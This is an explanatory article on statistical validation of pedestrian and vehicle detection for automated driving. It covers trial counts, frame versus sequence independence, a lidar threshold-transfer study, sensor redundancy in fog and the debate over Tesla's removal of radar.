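| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing such a test, which requires 299 trials without a miss. A team can plan to allow one miss, but it then needs 473 trials. It must decide this beforehand, since Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending a failed test raises the chance of passing an unsafe system.

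The same reasoning gives distances for road tests. In an example from the standard, unintended braking by an emergency braking system must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If drivers cause one such collision per 2 million kilometres, a test at 95% confidence requires 6 million kilometres without any unintended braking.

Most unintended braking does not end in a collision, so engineers may shorten the test. If a vehicle is close behind in one event in ten, and one in five of those events leads to a collision, then only one event in 50 causes harm. The acceptable rate becomes one unintended braking per 40,000 kilometres, and the test shrinks to 120,000 kilometres. But the road test does not check these estimates, and if the true proportion were one in 25, the test should have been twice as long.

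Splitting a failure rate into how often the trigger occurs and how often the system fails when the trigger occurs also reduces the test driving needed. Suppose recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that a car meets a pedestrian in dense fog no more than once per 10,000 kilometres. If the detector finds 368 out of 368 such pedestrians in independent trials, its miss rate is at most 1%, also with 97.5% confidence. Together, these bounds imply at most one such miss per million kilometres, with 95% confidence. Testing that claim directly on the road would take 3 million kilometres.

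Fog chambers and test tracks are valuable here, provided that their trials resemble encounters on the road. A trial that uses a dummy in a poncho one lane to the side may not. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it.

### Why video frames do not count as trials

A camera or lidar can supply 299 frames in less than a minute, but consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are nearly the same test repeated. Suppose a dataset has two annotated frames a second and each pedestrian stays in view for ten seconds, so that 15 pedestrians fill 300 frames. If the detector fails on one of them because of an unusual coat, it will probably fail in most of that person's 20 frames.

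If a detector succeeds in all 300 frames showing 15 pedestrians, the results support only an upper limit of 18% on its miss rate, because frames of the same pedestrian are not independent. Treating every frame as a separate test would make the limit appear to be 1%. Even the pedestrians may not be independent if they all crossed the same street in the same shower.

### The Patel and Jung test of thresholds in new conditions

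Patel and Jung show how much this choice matters in a lidar study from October 2026. They tested whether a detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another. They trained ensembles of four PointPillars networks, a common design for lidar data, on nuScenes and on KITTI, an older collection of recorded drives. They counted a box as a detection only if at least three of the four networks agreed on it.

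The system calculates two measures of uncertainty. The spatial indicator rises as the networks disagree more about the position and size of the box, and the existence indicator rises as their average confidence falls. The system rejects any detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame, averaged over frames. If one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, and the next frame has no accepted detections, the average is 5%. Because an empty frame counts as 0%, a threshold that rejects nearly everything can meet the target.

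Patel and Jung fixed three limits in advance, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% to explore when the test reaches a decision. They used a statistical procedure called Learn then Test to choose each threshold on data from one condition, so that the limit would hold there with 95% confidence. They then applied the same threshold to separate data from another condition. The test could find that the limit was met, that it was exceeded, or that the data were inconclusive.

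The researchers transferred thresholds between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, which had separately trained detectors. The transfer between datasets was a control, because the sensor, place and detector all differ at once. They ran each comparison in both directions and with five random splits of the data.

#### Results counted in frames

When frames were treated as independent trials, 168 of the 240 tests reached a decision. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Some transfers between distances failed in one or three divisions, and no transfer between weather conditions failed. At the looser 10% limit, thresholds transferred to far distance and those transferred to rain each failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Transfers in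 the opposite directions passed every time.

The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the same condition typically kept no more than 33%, so the transfer was not the main cause of the loss. On nuScenes, the ensemble had matched only 40% of annotated cars before these thresholds were applied. Keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with about 12% of the cars, although many of the others were presumably distant or hidden. A target for false detections therefore needs a second target for missed objects, as Patel and Jung say.

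#### Why the usual score gave no warning in rain

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty indicator by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows transfers that exceeded the 10% limit.

| Transfer | AUROC before → after | Share of wrong detections before → after |
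|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. The AUROC measures how well the indicator separates wrong detections from correct ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Suppose a threshold accepts 20% of wrong detections and 60% of correct ones. With 33 wrong and 67 correct detections, it accepts 6.6 wrong and 40.2 correct, so 14% of the accepted detections are wrong. With 42 wrong and 58 correct, 19% of the accepted detections are wrong, although the indicator separates them just as well.

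That accounts for only part of the rise. The wrong detections were also spread differently across frames, which matters because the target is an average over frames. The study does not show that rain caused the change, because the rainy scenes came from different places with different traffic. The dataset's label also does not distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

#### Results counted in recorded sequences

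A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and contains about 40 annotated frames. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 of the 240 tests reached a decision, all of them passes at the 10% limit on nuScenes. The tests no longer showed that any transfer failed, and they settled none of the three targets.

The datasets are too small to show that a threshold meets the 1% limit. Choosing the threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings without a false acceptance. Testing it takes another 368, a larger number because the test uses a stricter error probability. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and KITTI's has 45 drives. Each part of the divided data contained 9 to 12 rainy scenes, and even 12 without a false acceptance could support a limit of only about 22%.

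The frame counts suggest that the thresholds fail in rain and at far distance, but there are too few sequences to conclude this with the stated confidence. A safety case can use only the sequence result, which does not show that the thresholds are safe, so an analyst should treat both conditions as unverified. The study also covers only cars and one network design, and the nuScenes networks received about half their planned training. The failure rates depend on these details, but the reason for counting sequences rather than frames does not.

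A manufacturer can therefore calculate the minimum number of recordings before it sends out a car. It can also record rain far more often than rain occurs, since a test within one condition does not need the natural mix of conditions. Engineers account for that mix later, when they weight the conditions.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

ISO lists several ways to reduce the risk, including modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control to the driver. Which one helps depends on whether the sensor lost the signal or the network failed to use it. Comparing detectors trained with and without data from the condition, as in the fog experiments, is the best available guide to which of these happened.

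| Cause | Remedies likely to help | Remedies unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | a different kind of sensor, cleaning, limits on the ODD | more training images of the same condition |
| Limits of the network | more varied data, a redesigned detector, obstacle detection without classes | a second copy of the same network |
| Either | lower speed, a larger margin, an early warning to the driver | a higher confidence threshold |

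An additional sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the existing ones. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and fog makes up 2% of driving. Even if their errors in fog are otherwise independent, both miss 4% of pedestrians there, which is about one in 1,250 encounters overall. Each sensor misses about 0.5% overall, and multiplying those two rates would give only one in 40,000, because it ignores that fog impairs both sensors at once.

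If a radar that misses 1% of pedestrians in all weather replaced the lidar, the pair would miss only about one pedestrian in 20,000, even though the radar is worse overall than the lidar. The standard allows lower validation targets for redundant channels, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that engineers must first check for shared causes of failure. The rates in this example are invented, and the calculation assumes that either sensor can start the brakes, which means false detections from either one can also trigger braking.

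Excluding fog from the ODD removes it from the function's risk only if the car can detect that it is in fog. In *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, Yu, Li and colleagues propose software that monitors weather, road conditions and abnormal vehicle behaviour such as traffic violations, and they demonstrate a safe decision when rain degrades a lidar. Such a monitor can also fail, as the nine Tesla crashes suggest. Even with the restriction, someone still has to drive through the fog or stop, and a car that reaches its limit inside a fog bank needs a safe way to hand over control or stop.

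To address the network's limits, new training data must vary the objects as well as their postures. When Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on overturned models of a few vehicles, it learned little about other vehicles. Where the design excludes a posture, as upright template boxes do, changing the design takes less work than collecting thousands of images.

Lower speed helps with both causes. It shortens the distance the car needs to stop, which matters when bad conditions reduce detection range. If a lidar in fog with 50 metres' visibility detects dark clothing only at 21 metres, a car with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s² could stop in time from up to about 47 km/h. If a network never recognises a person lying down, slowing does not help the network detect them, but it makes the collision less severe and gives a driver more time to intervene.

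After any of these changes, analysts return to the specification and repeat the affected steps. For example, raising the threshold to prevent false braking can make the detector miss more pedestrians, so they assess that risk again.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla removed radar from its cars, and critics publicly dispute that choice because they consider a second kind of sensor essential in bad weather. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. It also quotes his argument that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and artificial networks are the only route to a general solution.

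The first argument is plausible for a particular system, because software that gives a coarse radar too much weight may brake for a sign above the road. But it concerns how to combine the data. Software that detects when radar is unreliable can give it little weight in clear air and more in fog. Musk's post contains no measurements of missed or ghost objects with and without radar.

The second argument shows only that vision can be enough for driving in conditions where people see well. In dense fog, people also crash, and careful drivers slow down. Whether cameras are enough in fog depends on the acceptance criterion. If a car only has to match a careful human, cameras might suffice as long as it recognises poor visibility and slows down too. If it has to keep driving at normal speed, it needs information that fog removes from any camera image.

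Physics supports the critics on radar. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, a pedestrian 40 metres away loses 91% of her contrast in a camera image, while a radar echo loses about 3% of its power. In Perez and colleagues' track tests, darkness made a production camera perform much worse but hardly affected a production radar. Jalopnik overstates the case by claiming that low visibility has little effect on lidar too, since the same fog removes more than 99% of the power of a lidar echo from 40 metres.

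NHTSA's findings support the critics less directly. In the additional crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have registered that vehicle, but the software would also have had to act on an echo from a stationary or slow object. The Uber car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg even though its radar and lidar had registered her more than five seconds before the impact.

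Track tests of complete cars do not settle whether radar helps either. Cars with radar have hit dummies at night, and the Model 3 in AAA's 2025 test avoided the dummy at night more often than two of its three rivals. But those tests took place in clear air, where radar adds the least. A fair comparison would run the same car through the same fog with and without radar data, using a network trained for each setup, and count both missed objects and false braking.
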